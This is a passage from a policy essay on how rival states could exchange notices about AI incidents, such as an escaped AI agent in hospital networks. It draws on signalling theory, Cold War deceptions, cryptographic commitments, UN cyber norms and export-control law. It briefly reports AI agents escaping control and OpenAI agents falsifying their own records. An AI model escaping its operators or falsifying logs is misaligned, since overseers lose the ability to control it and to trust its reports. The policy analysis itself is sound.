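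At this level of disagreement, A would have a reason to misreport on any finer scale. If A wanted a response only 2 points milder, it could report honestly using five ranges, but if it wanted one 25 points milder, B would learn nothing from the report. A five-level severity scale may therefore have only two meaningful levels when the sender wants the recipient to stay calm.

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if the two sides want the same thing, and the receiver might as well ignore the message if one side's gain is always the other's loss. A and B are between these extremes. They both want to stop an escaped agent, so B can put some trust in A's list of infected machines. But they disagree about who should take the blame, so B should discount what A says about intent.

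Unverifiable assurances can still help when neither side wants a war. Ruhl recounts that in 2020, when Chinese commanders feared an American attack, General Mark Milley reportedly assured his counterpart that he would call before any attack. A country planning a surprise attack would say the same, but the United States presumably had as much reason as China to prevent an accidental war.

### How far should B's belief move?

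Suppose B estimates from its logs that there is a 60% chance an intrusion was accidental. A then sends a notice calling it an accident. The table shows what B should conclude, using 100 hypothetical intrusions of this kind, of which 60 are accidents and 40 are attacks.

| | A would say "accident" either way | Lying is costly |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents that A reports as accidents | 60 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
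| Attacks that A reports as accidents | 40 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Chance that the intrusion was an accident, given a notice | 60 in 100, or 60% | 54 in 62, or 87% |
| Chance that it was an accident, given silence | A is never silent | 6 in 38, or 16% |

In the first column B has learned nothing. In the second, A lies about only a fifth of its attacks, and Bayes' rule gives

(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.87

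The last row shows how much worse silence looks once notices are credible.

The effect is much weaker if A's company is slow to notice its own agents, as OpenAI was in July. If A reports only 30% of accidents on the first day, silence that day lowers B's estimate only from 60% to 57%.

A notice usually contains some claims the receiver can check and some it can't. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to fully verifiable messages. When everything is verifiable, a sender can withhold information but not lie. A list of machines in B is close to the verifiable end, whereas a statement about what A's engineers intended is close to cheap talk.

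How much a state risks by lying depends on the chance that somebody exposes the lie and on what happens then. Two false accounts from the Cold War suggest that this risk can vary greatly.

### The Soviet meat story

In April and May 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was believable because anthrax was endemic among the region's livestock and animals south of the city had died of it. American intelligence agencies thought the spores had come from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) recounts that Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence, doubted the agencies' view. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

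*Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (Einsel, 1988), an American intelligence memorandum, noted that Moscow had at first admitted to few deaths or none, but by 1986 was reporting 64. In the new account, about two-thirds of the victims were men, nearly all were adults, and no household had more than one case, which would be surprising if families had been eating infected meat.

In May 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted publicly that military work had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Meselson led a team to the city the next month. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team used a compensation list, gravestones, autopsy notes and interviews with families to work out where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that, of the 66 patients whose homes and workplaces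 the team knew, 57 had probably spent their days in a strip about four kilometres long, running south from the military facility. Five victims from other parts of the city had attended army reserve classes in the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. The wind blew along the strip for most of that day, but not on the other days between the start of the classes and the first recorded illness. Six villages where livestock had died lay further along the same line.

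The wind readings came from an archive in Colorado, but American analysts could do little with such readings until they learned where the victims had been, which only people in Sverdlovsk could tell them.

The lie harmed relations with Washington. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in '79* (1992) reports that the Reagan administration made Sverdlovsk the main basis for its yearly charge that Moscow was violating the treaty against biological weapons. Without an honest account, the Americans also imagined a worse accident. A pamphlet attached to Einsel's memorandum described a probable explosion and cited reports of a thousand or more cases, but people from the Soviet programme later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

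But the charge of a treaty violation was true, and the lie helped hide the programme for years. Soviet leaders may have thought the secrecy was worth the mistrust.

Lying also made it harder for Soviet officials to be honest later. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a foreign ministry proposal to tell the West that the outbreak was under investigation. The defence minister objected to sharing information with the Americans because it would contradict earlier Soviet claims, and the foreign ministry backed down. Soviet officials also lied to each other. Yeltsin, who had been the region's party chief in 1979, believed the KGB and the military had lied to him. An official who sends B a false notice may therefore believe it is true.

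### The American weather plane

On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, also near Sverdlovsk. CQ Almanac's *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting* (1960) gives a day-by-day account. On 5 May the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced only that his forces had shot down an American plane. The State Department suggested it was a weather plane that had strayed across the border after its pilot had oxygen trouble. The next day the United States repeated this story to Moscow in a diplomatic note, now held by the National Archives, and a State Department spokesman denied that the United States had ever deliberately tried to violate Soviet airspace.

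On 7 May Khrushchev revealed that the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was alive and had confessed. He also displayed photographs of Soviet airfields taken from the plane. He said he had kept all this back "to see what the Americans would invent".

American officials had some reason to expect their story to hold. They thought Powers was dead, and Dulles (1960) told senators in *Statement by Mr. Allen W. Dulles, Director of Central Intelligence* that the U-2's real weather work had "afforded natural cover" for the spying. Andrews writes that they also had another U-2 painted with NASA's insignia. After Khrushchev's speech, the State Department admitted that a spy flight had probably taken place but said, again falsely, that Washington had not authorised it. President Eisenhower took full responsibility on 11 May.

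Five days later the Paris summit collapsed, and Khrushchev withdrew his invitation to Eisenhower to visit the Soviet Union. The lie's effect is hard to judge, because Khrushchev's demands in Paris were about the flights. Eisenhower thought Khrushchev had come to wreck the meeting. Khrushchev's biographer William Taubman, quoted by Deseret News, thought the "clumsy lie" and the slow release of the truth had made a bad situation worse.

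The lie may also have made later American denials less credible. When Soviet forces shot down another American plane that July, Washington denied that the plane had entered Soviet airspace and offered a joint investigation, according to *The RB-47 Airplane Incident*. Moscow would probably have rejected the denial anyway, but other governments now had a reason to doubt it.

The weather-plane story lasted two days because the Soviets had the pilot and the film, while the meat story lasted thirteen years because most of the evidence was in a city that foreigners could not visit. An AI incident notice from A is likely to contain some claims that B can check against its own evidence and others that it can't. Within hours, B could catch a lie about what the agent did in B's hospitals, but it might never catch one about why A's company was running the agent. A can also withhold evidence that outsiders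 would normally see, as some suspected Russia of doing after the Nyonoksa explosion.

### Making a notice harder to fake

B could do as Khrushchev did and keep back one detail from its logs, such as the name of a file the agent left on a hospital server, to see whether A mentions it. If A does, it almost certainly has the agent's records. This would help B catch invented incidents and people posing as A's government. It would not prove that the incident was an accident, because A would also know the file's name if it had attacked on purpose.

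To judge intent, B needs evidence that it can check on its own systems and that an attacker would not want to give up. Suppose A lists every machine in B that the agent entered and every password it took there. If the agent escaped by accident, A loses little, but if A's spies sent it, they lose the access they gained. An attacker might list forty machines and leave out three to keep access to them. If B finds those three, it should consider what they are used for. If they belong to small clinics, the omission would suggest incomplete records, but it would be harder to explain as a mistake if they were defence ministry servers.

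The regular non-emergency exchanges that Elmgren and Koh recommend would help in a different way. Aumann and Hart (2003) found in *Long Cheap Talk* that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even if one side knows everything the other does and more. Regular exchanges would also build a record that B could check. However, A's honesty about trivial incidents is weak evidence that it would be honest about a grave one, because it had no reason to lie about the trivial ones. A patient government might even build up trust to exploit it once. B should give more weight to notices that embarrassed A and proved accurate.

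B should also distinguish a lie from a mistake. OpenAI's first explanation of its agents' motives was wrong, apparently in good faith, so a sender that corrects its own errors deserves some credit. But even a sender with a good record may be disbelieved. Putin, for example, dismissed the American warnings before the Crocus City Hall attack.

### How a cryptographic commitment works

A can also prove that it has not changed its account of the incident, without showing B all of it on the first day. A does this with a hash function, a public rule that turns a document of any length into a short fingerprint.

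1. A writes its account, adds a long random string and computes the fingerprint of the whole text.
2. A sends B the fingerprint and keeps the text secret.
3. Months later, A releases the text, including the random string.
4. B computes the fingerprint itself and checks that it matches the first one.

Nobody knows a practical way to write a second document with the same fingerprint.

The random string, or padding, stops B from guessing the text. Suppose A commits to the sentence "The company noticed the agent after 36 hours." If both governments use the same template, B can guess the wording and try every number from 1 to 500 in a fraction of a second. With 256 random bits added, B would have to try about 10⁷⁷ strings for each number.

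Anthropic used fingerprints of this kind in 2026 for flaws that its models had found in other people's software. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that over 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Anthropic published fingerprints of the details it was withholding and promised to release those details once the flaws were patched.

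Anthropic's (2026) public ledger of software flaws had 7,349 entries by 2 November. Before Anthropic notifies the software's maintainers, an entry shows only a fingerprint and a date. Afterwards, Anthropic adds the flaw's severity and discovery date. It names the software and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends.

Governments should copy the ledger's rule that withdrawn entries stay visible. Otherwise A could commit to an honest account and a false one on the same day, and later reveal whichever suited it. But Anthropic warns that the ledger's "date committed" comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the date when it computed the fingerprint or first listed it. An outsider who wants proof of timing needs a saved copy of the ledger. A should therefore send its fingerprint directly to B, which can record when it arrived.

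A commitment proves that a document existed by a certain time and has not changed since, but not that its contents are true. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the findings from Anthropic's models and could not confirm about 6% of them as real flaws. A fingerprint would preserve those unconfirmed findings just as well as the confirmed ones. A government can also commit to a lie. The United States could have sent Moscow a fingerprint of its weather-plane story on 1 May 1960. A Soviet commitment in 1979 would have made it harder to revise the number of deaths later, but it would not have shown that the meat story was false.

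A commitment to the agent's raw logs would be harder to abuse, because A would have to forge thousands of entries before it knew what B's servers had recorded. But METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their own records, so logs that no person has edited can still be wrong.

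## What can be said to a rival suspected of causing the incident?

If state A's company hasn't noticed that its agent has escaped, or A's government has decided to keep quiet, state B has to send the first message. B's responders can see an unfamiliar program moving through hospital networks, and much of its traffic comes from addresses in A. They don't know whether a company in A has lost control of an agent, criminals are renting servers there, or A's intelligence service is responsible.

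B could ask A for help, but this would show A what B has detected. Suppose A's spies sent the agent, and B has found it in three hospitals but missed it in eight other organisations. If B lists the three hospitals in its request, the spies learn that their access to the other eight is undetected. If B says nothing, it can watch the intruder without alerting it, but the harm continues, and a company that could stop its own agent may not know that it needs to. If B accuses A, officials in A may refuse to help because helping would look like an admission.

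B can avoid some of these costs by describing the effects and asking for action without saying who is responsible:

> Since Monday, automated activity has disrupted computers at hospitals in B. Some of it comes from the network addresses below, which are in your country. Please find out what is running there, stop it if you can, and preserve the records. We have not concluded who is responsible. Please acknowledge this message within two hours, and tell us by tomorrow what you have done.

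B can truthfully send this message no matter who is responsible. A's company could compare the addresses with its own records, and A's police could take them to whoever rents out the servers. If A's spies are responsible, they learn that B has noticed something. B can limit what else they learn by listing only addresses it has already blocked, since the spies would notice the blocks anyway.

### How suspicious B can be and still ask

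Suppose B could send A all its traces, and take some invented numbers. If A's government is innocent, the traces help it stop the agent sooner, which saves B $50 million. If A's government is guilty, its spies learn how to hide, which costs B $100 million. B should send everything only if it thinks the chance that A is guilty is below one in three.

The short notice gives A less information, so it might save B only $40 million. But a guilty government would also learn less from it, and the cost might fall to $20 million. B should then send it unless it is more than two-thirds sure that A is guilty. A shorter notice is therefore worth sending even to a rival that B suspects more strongly, as long as it still contains enough for an innocent government to act on.

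### An accident, a crime or a state operation

Once B has a better idea of what happened, its later messages should differ.

| | Accident in a laboratory in A | Criminals in A | Operation by A's government |
|---|---|---|---|
| What B needs | The company stops every copy and explains what the agent was doing | Police seize the servers and arrest the people running them | Somebody with authority orders it to stop |
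| What B should add to the notice | Times and traces that would help the company recognise its agent | Evidence that A's police can use, such as account names and payment records | What has to stop, by when, and what B will do otherwise |
| What B should leave out | How its monitoring works | Anything that would help the criminals if a corrupt official passed it on | Nearly all technical detail |
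| Who should receive it | The incident channel's technical staff | A's police and national response team | A's political leaders |

Some incidents fit more than one category. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, interviewed by VOA, divides AI incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks. A military AI agent that A built to enter country C's networks, but that spread by mistake into B's hospitals, would be both. A's officials might be glad to help B stop it if B did not ask what it was for. Criminals can also work for a government or be tolerated by one.

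Rivals sometimes act against criminals on each other's behalf. At their meeting in Geneva in June 2021, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed to start consultations on cybersecurity. In January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, said it had arrested members of the ransomware group REvil at Washington's request. *Russia’s Cyber Diplomacy*, from the Russian think tank PIR Center, calls this period a "short-lived" détente and dates its end to February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine.

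### Whose agent is it?

B can't trace an AI agent from a network address the way Pakistan tracked India's stray missile in 2022, because the address identifies only the last computer the traffic passed through. To hold somebody responsible for the agent, B must know where it was running, whose model it used, who started it, and whether they intended what it did. The answers can point to different countries. For example, Claude is an American model, but Anthropic believed the Chinese state was behind the GTG-1002 campaign that used it. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, the model's origin is very weak evidence of who started it.

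At first the victim may not even know which model attacked it, as Hugging Face did not in July.

Somebody could also exploit this uncertainty to get another state blamed. Tyazhlova, in *Statement by Representative of the Russian Federation Ms.Irina Tyazhlova*, warned a UN working group about such "false flag" attacks. The risk is real, though Russia has an interest in raising it because other governments often accuse it of cyberattacks. A group that wanted B to blame A could rent servers in A and run a model made there.

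### The 2013 cyber link and the 2016 election

The United States and Russia had channels for this kind of message. The Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the American response to Russia's election interference describes three measures that Presidents Obama and Putin agreed on in June 2013. They connected the two countries' computer emergency response teams and set up a direct line between senior White House and Kremlin officials. They also let their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which already exchanged arms control notices, pass messages about cyber incidents.

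The United States first used the risk reduction link for a cyber incident on 31 October 2016, eight days before the presidential election. The message seems to have gone by email, according to the intelligence blog post *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016), although the press called the link the "Red Phone". David Ignatius of the Washington Post, quoted by VOA, wrote that the message followed a template for crisis communication.

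The message was a poor test of notifying a rival without blaming it, because the United States had publicly blamed Russia on 7 October for breaking into the Democratic National Committee. American officials had also warned Russia privately at least four times. John Brennan, the CIA's director, raised the interference with the head of the FSB in August, and Obama confronted Putin in September. Obama was deliberately vague about the consequences then, but he was more specific in a written warning on 7 October. Putin replied about a week later, denying everything and mentioning that Russia was still a nuclear power.

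The committee's published report blacks out a key passage of the message sent on the link, but says the message referred to the October accusation and to the scanning of state election systems. According to an American official quoted by NBC Philadelphia, one part of the message said that international law, including the law of armed conflict, "applies to actions in cyberspace".

The committee knew of eight messages on the link, four from each side, but only three had substance. The United States followed its first message with more technical information about the activity. Russia denied any connection and said it had been a victim of some of the same activity. This reply could have led the two sides to compare evidence, or it could have been a way to avoid doing so. Neither side seems to have pursued a comparison, given how few of the messages had substance.

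Officials disagreed about whether using the link was provocative. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, did not consider it escalatory, because Russia often complained that Washington was not using official channels. James Stavridis, NATO's former supreme commander, called it "a dramatic step", according to The Independent. The link was the proper place for the message, but nobody had used it for a cyber incident before, so its first use was bound to seem dramatic. This is another reason to use an AI channel regularly before a crisis.

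It is also unclear whether the message worked. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, later told Congress that the activity "seemed to have curtailed", but CyberScoop connects his remark with the public accusation of 7 October, and cites an unnamed official who called Russia's reply on the link "noncommittal". Rice thought American deterrence had some effect but could not be certain. Several private warnings and a public accusation came close together, so nobody can isolate the effect of one message. Russia may also have done most of what it intended by then.

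The events of 2016 show how long attribution takes. Jeh Johnson, the homeland security secretary, recalled that on 1 October the administration had still not decided to blame Russia. Rice said the intelligence agencies took longer than she had hoped to reach a confident conclusion. Avril Haines, her deputy, said officials wanted a solid case so that they would not have to retract any of it later. They were right to be careful, but a hospital with an AI agent in its servers cannot wait months. In the summer of 2016, Washington could have sent Moscow the addresses that were scanning election systems and asked it to stop the scanning, without saying who was behind it. Russia would have had less to deny, though it might still have denied the scanning.

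### What the UN norms ask of the suspected state

In 2015 a UN group of experts from twenty countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for states' behaviour in cyberspace. Two of them bear directly on B's request:

- A state should not knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful acts carried out with computers.
- A state should respond to appropriate requests for help from another state whose critical infrastructure is under malicious attack. If the attack comes from its own territory, it should respond to appropriate requests to reduce the harm.

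In 2021, a second expert group said that the victim should notify the state from which the activity comes, and that this state should acknowledge the notice and make reasonable efforts to help. The group added that sending a notice does not in itself imply that the recipient is responsible, and that acknowledging one does not mean agreeing with it. B's notice could cite both of these last statements.

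The word "knowingly" gives B another reason to send the notice. Once it arrives, A can no longer say that it did not know about the activity and has to explain why it did nothing.

The norms apply less clearly to an escaped agent than to a hacker. One refers to "wrongful" acts and the other to "malicious" ones, but a company that loses control of a test may have intended no harm. A could therefore argue that neither norm applies, and B could not prove otherwise until it knew what had happened. The United States and China could avoid this problem by agreeing that their channel covers harmful activity whether or not anyone intended it.

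### The directory of contact points

B also has to know whom to contact. *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that UN expert reports suggested a directory of national contacts in 2013 and 2015. The directory opened in May 2024. Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024) reports that 92 states had named contacts by 9 May, four months after the UN invited them to. The UN has since run "ping" tests to see whether the contacts answer. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states* says the UN planned a simulation for early 2025.

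The best public evidence that states use the directory for more than tests is a Russian complaint. At a UN meeting in July 2026, Russia's delegate said that 125 states had joined but that some governments ignored Russian requests for political reasons. The automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, also records the delegate saying that some states had listed organisations with no authority to cooperate, and that some technical contacts were not always available. Putin made a similar complaint in 2021, when he said that Russia had answered every American request about cyber incidents and the United States had ignored all of Russia's.

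Outsiders can't check these claims without seeing the requests. Some of the requests may have been sincere, and others may have been attempts to find out what Western governments had detected. Russia also wants technical contacts to exchange precise data. Responders need such data, but a victim that suspects Russia would be especially reluctant to supply it.

Other governments want the directory to have a narrower role. Australia warned at the same meeting against overwhelming contacts with requests, especially in small states. The European Union's *EU Statement* (2026) describes the directory as a tool for states that have no other means of contact, and says it should not replace existing ones. Thailand suggested marking the standard message with its level of urgency and confidentiality, which would be an easy improvement to B's notice too.

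The most encouraging example is Tonga, though it involved friendly states rather than rivals. When attackers hit its health system in 2025, Tonga got help quickly through its existing relationships. Tonga, Australia and New Zealand publicly said who was responsible only later. The directory may be most useful to states without such relationships, but other states are also most likely to ignore their requests.

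### Should hostile incidents stay out of the AI channel?

Elmgren and Koh have good reasons for keeping state-attributed incidents out of their proposed channel. If the channel carries accusations, A's engineers will need a lawyer's approval before answering any question, and even a notice about a harmless malfunction may look like the start of a dispute. A government that expects blame may also stop answering. Elmgren and Koh point out that China left its defence link with the United States unused during the 2023 balloon incident. Technical staff also can't order an intelligence service to end an operation. And B would be foolish to keep sending its best traces to the government that was attacking it.

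Nobody knows at first whether an incident is a state operation. If officials have to rule that out before they use the channel, the careful ones will wait, and the channel will be useless in the hours when it matters most. If there were a separate channel for hostile incidents, B's choice of channel would reveal its suspicions. If B telephoned A's leaders instead of the technical staff, A would take the call as an accusation whatever B said.

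The two governments could solve most of this by keeping accusations out of the channel and allowing reports of every incident with serious effects. They would agree in advance not to treat a notice as an accusation or a reply as a confession. If B later became confident that A's government was responsible, B's leaders would raise it with A's leaders. B's technical staff would stop sending new traces but would still answer the telephone, because B might be wrong or A might have lost control of its own agent.

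A guilty government could still use the channel to stall by replying every day that it was investigating. B shouldn't treat slowness alone as a sign of guilt, because A's company may be slow to recognise its own agent, as OpenAI was. B should ask for steps that an innocent government can take before it knows the cause, such as disconnecting the listed addresses and preserving the records. If A takes them, B still won't know who started the agent, but the attacks from those addresses will stop. If A refuses without giving a reason, B has better grounds for suspicion than when it sent the notice.

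## What secrecy and export control law permits

Secrecy and export control laws limit what companies and officials may tell foreigners, even when both governments want the warning to get through. The engineers who answer the telephone in state A may know which hospitals the agent has entered but still need a lawyer's permission to say so. Suppose A is the United States, B is China, and an American company has written a report that lists the affected servers, explains how the agent got into them and includes part of its log.

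### An American report on its way to Beijing

The company can give the report to a US agency without an export licence, as long as the report stays in the country and no foreign national reads it. To forward the report, the agency needs the company's consent or a law that permits the disclosure, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. Companies could consent in advance.

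The agency also has to check whether anything in the report is classified. Under Executive Order 13526 (2009), officials can classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it and its release could be expected to damage national security. A company's own log doesn't normally qualify, however alarming it is. But if an agency adds what American spies saw in Chinese networks, the report falls under the same foreign disclosure rules as tearlines. The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment. They couldn't lawfully classify the report just because the company took thirty-six hours to notice its agent, though they might have other grounds for doing so.

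Unclassified information can still need an export licence. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Most technology can go to China without a licence, but some kinds on a control list can't. Almost anything under the regulations needs a licence if the sender knows it is going to Chinese military intelligence. Emailing a file to Beijing counts as an export, as does showing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in California.

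Government agencies have an easier route, because an exception in the regulations lets them export items as part of legally authorised programmes with foreign governments. The incident channel could probably qualify, but a company that telephoned a Chinese official directly couldn't count on the exception. A military agent would be harder to discuss by any route, because the State Department controls technical data about weapons under separate rules and its policy is to refuse licences for China.

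The Commerce Department's rules do not apply to information published without restrictions on its further spread, with a few exceptions such as some encryption software. Posting it on a public website is enough. The company might therefore need a licence to send a page privately to one Chinese response team, but not to put the same page online, where Chinese intelligence officers and criminals can also read it. This exemption is sensible for textbooks and scientific papers, but it makes public release, the riskiest way to disclose an incident report, the easiest one legally.

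### The exemption for responding to cyber incidents

Explaining how the agent got in is a particular problem because export rules treat some knowledge about hacking as a controlled technology. These rules come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty countries agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. Its members include the United States and Russia but not China.

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added tools for creating, operating or delivering "intrusion software" to their export control list. Intrusion software is, roughly, software that gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how the machine behaves. The members were worried about companies selling spying tools to repressive governments. They also controlled technology for developing intrusion software, but not the software itself.

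Security researchers feared that this phrase covered their ordinary work. Researchers who report a flaw often have to show the software's maker how to exploit it, and that explanation could easily count as technology for developing intrusion software. When the Commerce Department proposed an American version of the rule in May 2015, Google said it might need thousands of licences. Later that year, Hewlett-Packard pulled out of sponsoring a hacking competition in Japan because of the legal uncertainty.

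The Commerce Department dropped its proposal, and the United States asked the other members to reopen the text. In December 2017 they agreed that the technology controls would not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with whoever is responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair. This is very close to what A wants to do in the escaped-agent scenario, and the definition doesn't exclude rivals.

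The United States was more restrictive when it put the controls into its own regulations. Its rule, which took effect in March 2022, kept the 2017 exemption for technology but created a separate licence exception for controlled software and equipment. That exception excludes most government recipients in countries such as China and Russia, even for incident response. It allows some exports to response teams in places such as Israel and Taiwan. Microsoft objected that companies would struggle to tell whether a foreign researcher was acting for a government, but the Commerce Department kept the restriction.

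The same exception treats civilian hospitals favourably, so an American company might be able to send a controlled tool to a hospital in Shanghai but not to China's national response team, which is better able to use it. Even sending it to the hospital is uncertain, because most large Chinese hospitals are public and might count as part of the government.

The table gives an ordinary reading of these rules for each part of the report. A lawyer who knew the details of the incident might disagree with some of it.

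| Part of the report | Sent privately to China's government | Published for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| The affected servers | Probably no licence | No licence |
| A written account of how the agent got in | No licence under the intrusion software rules, if the recipient is responsible for the repair | No licence |
| A controlled hacking tool that the agent left behind | A licence, or the exception for government programmes | Usually no licence, but anyone could use the tool |
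| The company's confidential logs | The company's consent, if an agency sends them | The same |
| What American spies saw | Foreign disclosure approval | Declassification |

The exemption in the second row depends on who receives the account. China's national response team helps coordinate repairs but the Ministry of State Security does not, so if the team passes everything to the ministry, an American lawyer could reasonably question whether the exemption still applies. A published rule on which Chinese offices may read a notice would help the Americans legally as well as politically.

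### Model weights and the June 2026 letter

No sensible notice would include a model's weights, but export controls on weights suggest how the US government might treat other information about a model. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that the control applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted published weights. The Commerce Department did not think any existing model met these criteria.

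The control never had any practical effect. The Trump administration announced the rule's rescission in May 2025, though Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, write that it rescinded the rule then. A year later GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, found the rule still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), noting that it had "never been enforced". According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), this also removed the entry for model weights.

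No American rule currently singles out model weights, but the Commerce Department can still restrict one company's model by letter, as it did in June. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes "is-informed" letters, unpublished notices in which the department tells a company that it needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. The department has often used them to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

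The letter that Anthropic received at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June went much further. It required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it switched off both models for everybody.

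Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company said it had seen a demonstration that found only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

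Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the rule on military-intelligence users. Both powers already existed, but nobody had used the second to deny all foreigners access to something.

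Treating access to a model as an export was also new. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if they receive no code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, and the bill would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bill had not become law by November, when the department asserted a similar power over data centres. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the June letter, partly on these grounds.

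The restriction ended before these legal questions were close to being resolved. On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Fable began returning to users worldwide on 1 July, but National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* described Mythos that month as still limited to approved American institutions. The government evidently kept some say over who could use Mythos after the legal order was withdrawn.

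The letter restricted the models and access to them, so it probably wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from telling Beijing which servers an escaped agent had entered. But it could have made the investigation much slower, because Anthropic's foreign engineers could not have run either model to reproduce the failure, at least for the first two weeks. A foreign hospital that used Fable to defend its network would have lost access to Fable that evening. A careful lawyer might also have held back the agent's logs. On one reading that Mayer Brown suggests, the department's real concern was what the models could produce for an attacker, and the logs would contain output of that kind.

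But the same speed could help in an emergency. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that the June order had no interagency review and needed none. If one department can block a model worldwide in an evening, it should be able to approve a warning to a response team just as quickly.

### A Chinese report on its way to Washington

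Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent has entered American hospital networks. The company must first determine whether it has to tell its own government. China's cybersecurity incident rules, which took effect on 1 November 2025, require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within an hour and most other network operators to do so within four. These reports go to the authorities and not necessarily to the public, according to Homeland Security News Wire.

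These deadlines are much tighter than those in any general American rule for AI companies, but the rules seem to be written mainly for victims. A company whose own network is working normally while its agent breaks into servers in Ohio could argue that it has no incident to report.

The company also has to consider whether its report contains state secrets. These can include scientific and technological matters if a leak might harm national security or interests. China revised its State Secrets Law in February 2024, effective that May, and added "work secrets", a looser category of official information that is not a state secret but could still do harm if it leaked. Secrecy officials decide unclear cases. A company that works for the armed forces would be unwise to decide alone, so it would probably send nothing until an official had approved it.

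Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law also bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without permission from the "competent" Chinese authorities. The article does not name those authorities or set a deadline for their decision. A company can be fined up to 5 million yuan for a serious violation. The article would clearly cover a log sent to the FBI. It might not cover one sent to the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, but the department also enforces export law, so a cautious company would ask for permission first.

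A company that wants to send "important data" out of China may also need a security assessment from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can take 45 working days. If an incident report describes a flaw in someone else's software, China's 2021 vulnerability rules limit which foreigners the company may tell.

Most of these obstacles are smaller if the Chinese government sends the notice, because the officials who would have to approve it work for that government. They might still have to consult the secrecy authorities, but they wouldn't need a company to take the legal risk. This is a good argument for the government channel that Washington and Beijing have chosen. Because of the same obstacles, American responders can't expect to get much information directly from a Chinese company's engineers, even if the engineers want to help.

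### Z.ai's withdrawn ledger

The Chinese company Z.ai took a more open approach on 14 August 2026, when it launched its GLM-5.3 model along with a public Security Disclosure Ledger for flaws that its AI systems had helped to find. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the company claimed to have found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. It had publicly disclosed 53 and was withholding the rest while it notified the projects.

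Z.ai later took the ledger off its website, according to Homeland Security News Wire, and now says it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. The outlet infers that the government may stop Chinese companies from disclosing information even when they want to. That is plausible, especially since future findings will go through state databases, but the outlet cites no order from a regulator. Z.ai might instead have acted out of caution or had second thoughts about advertising so many unfixed flaws.

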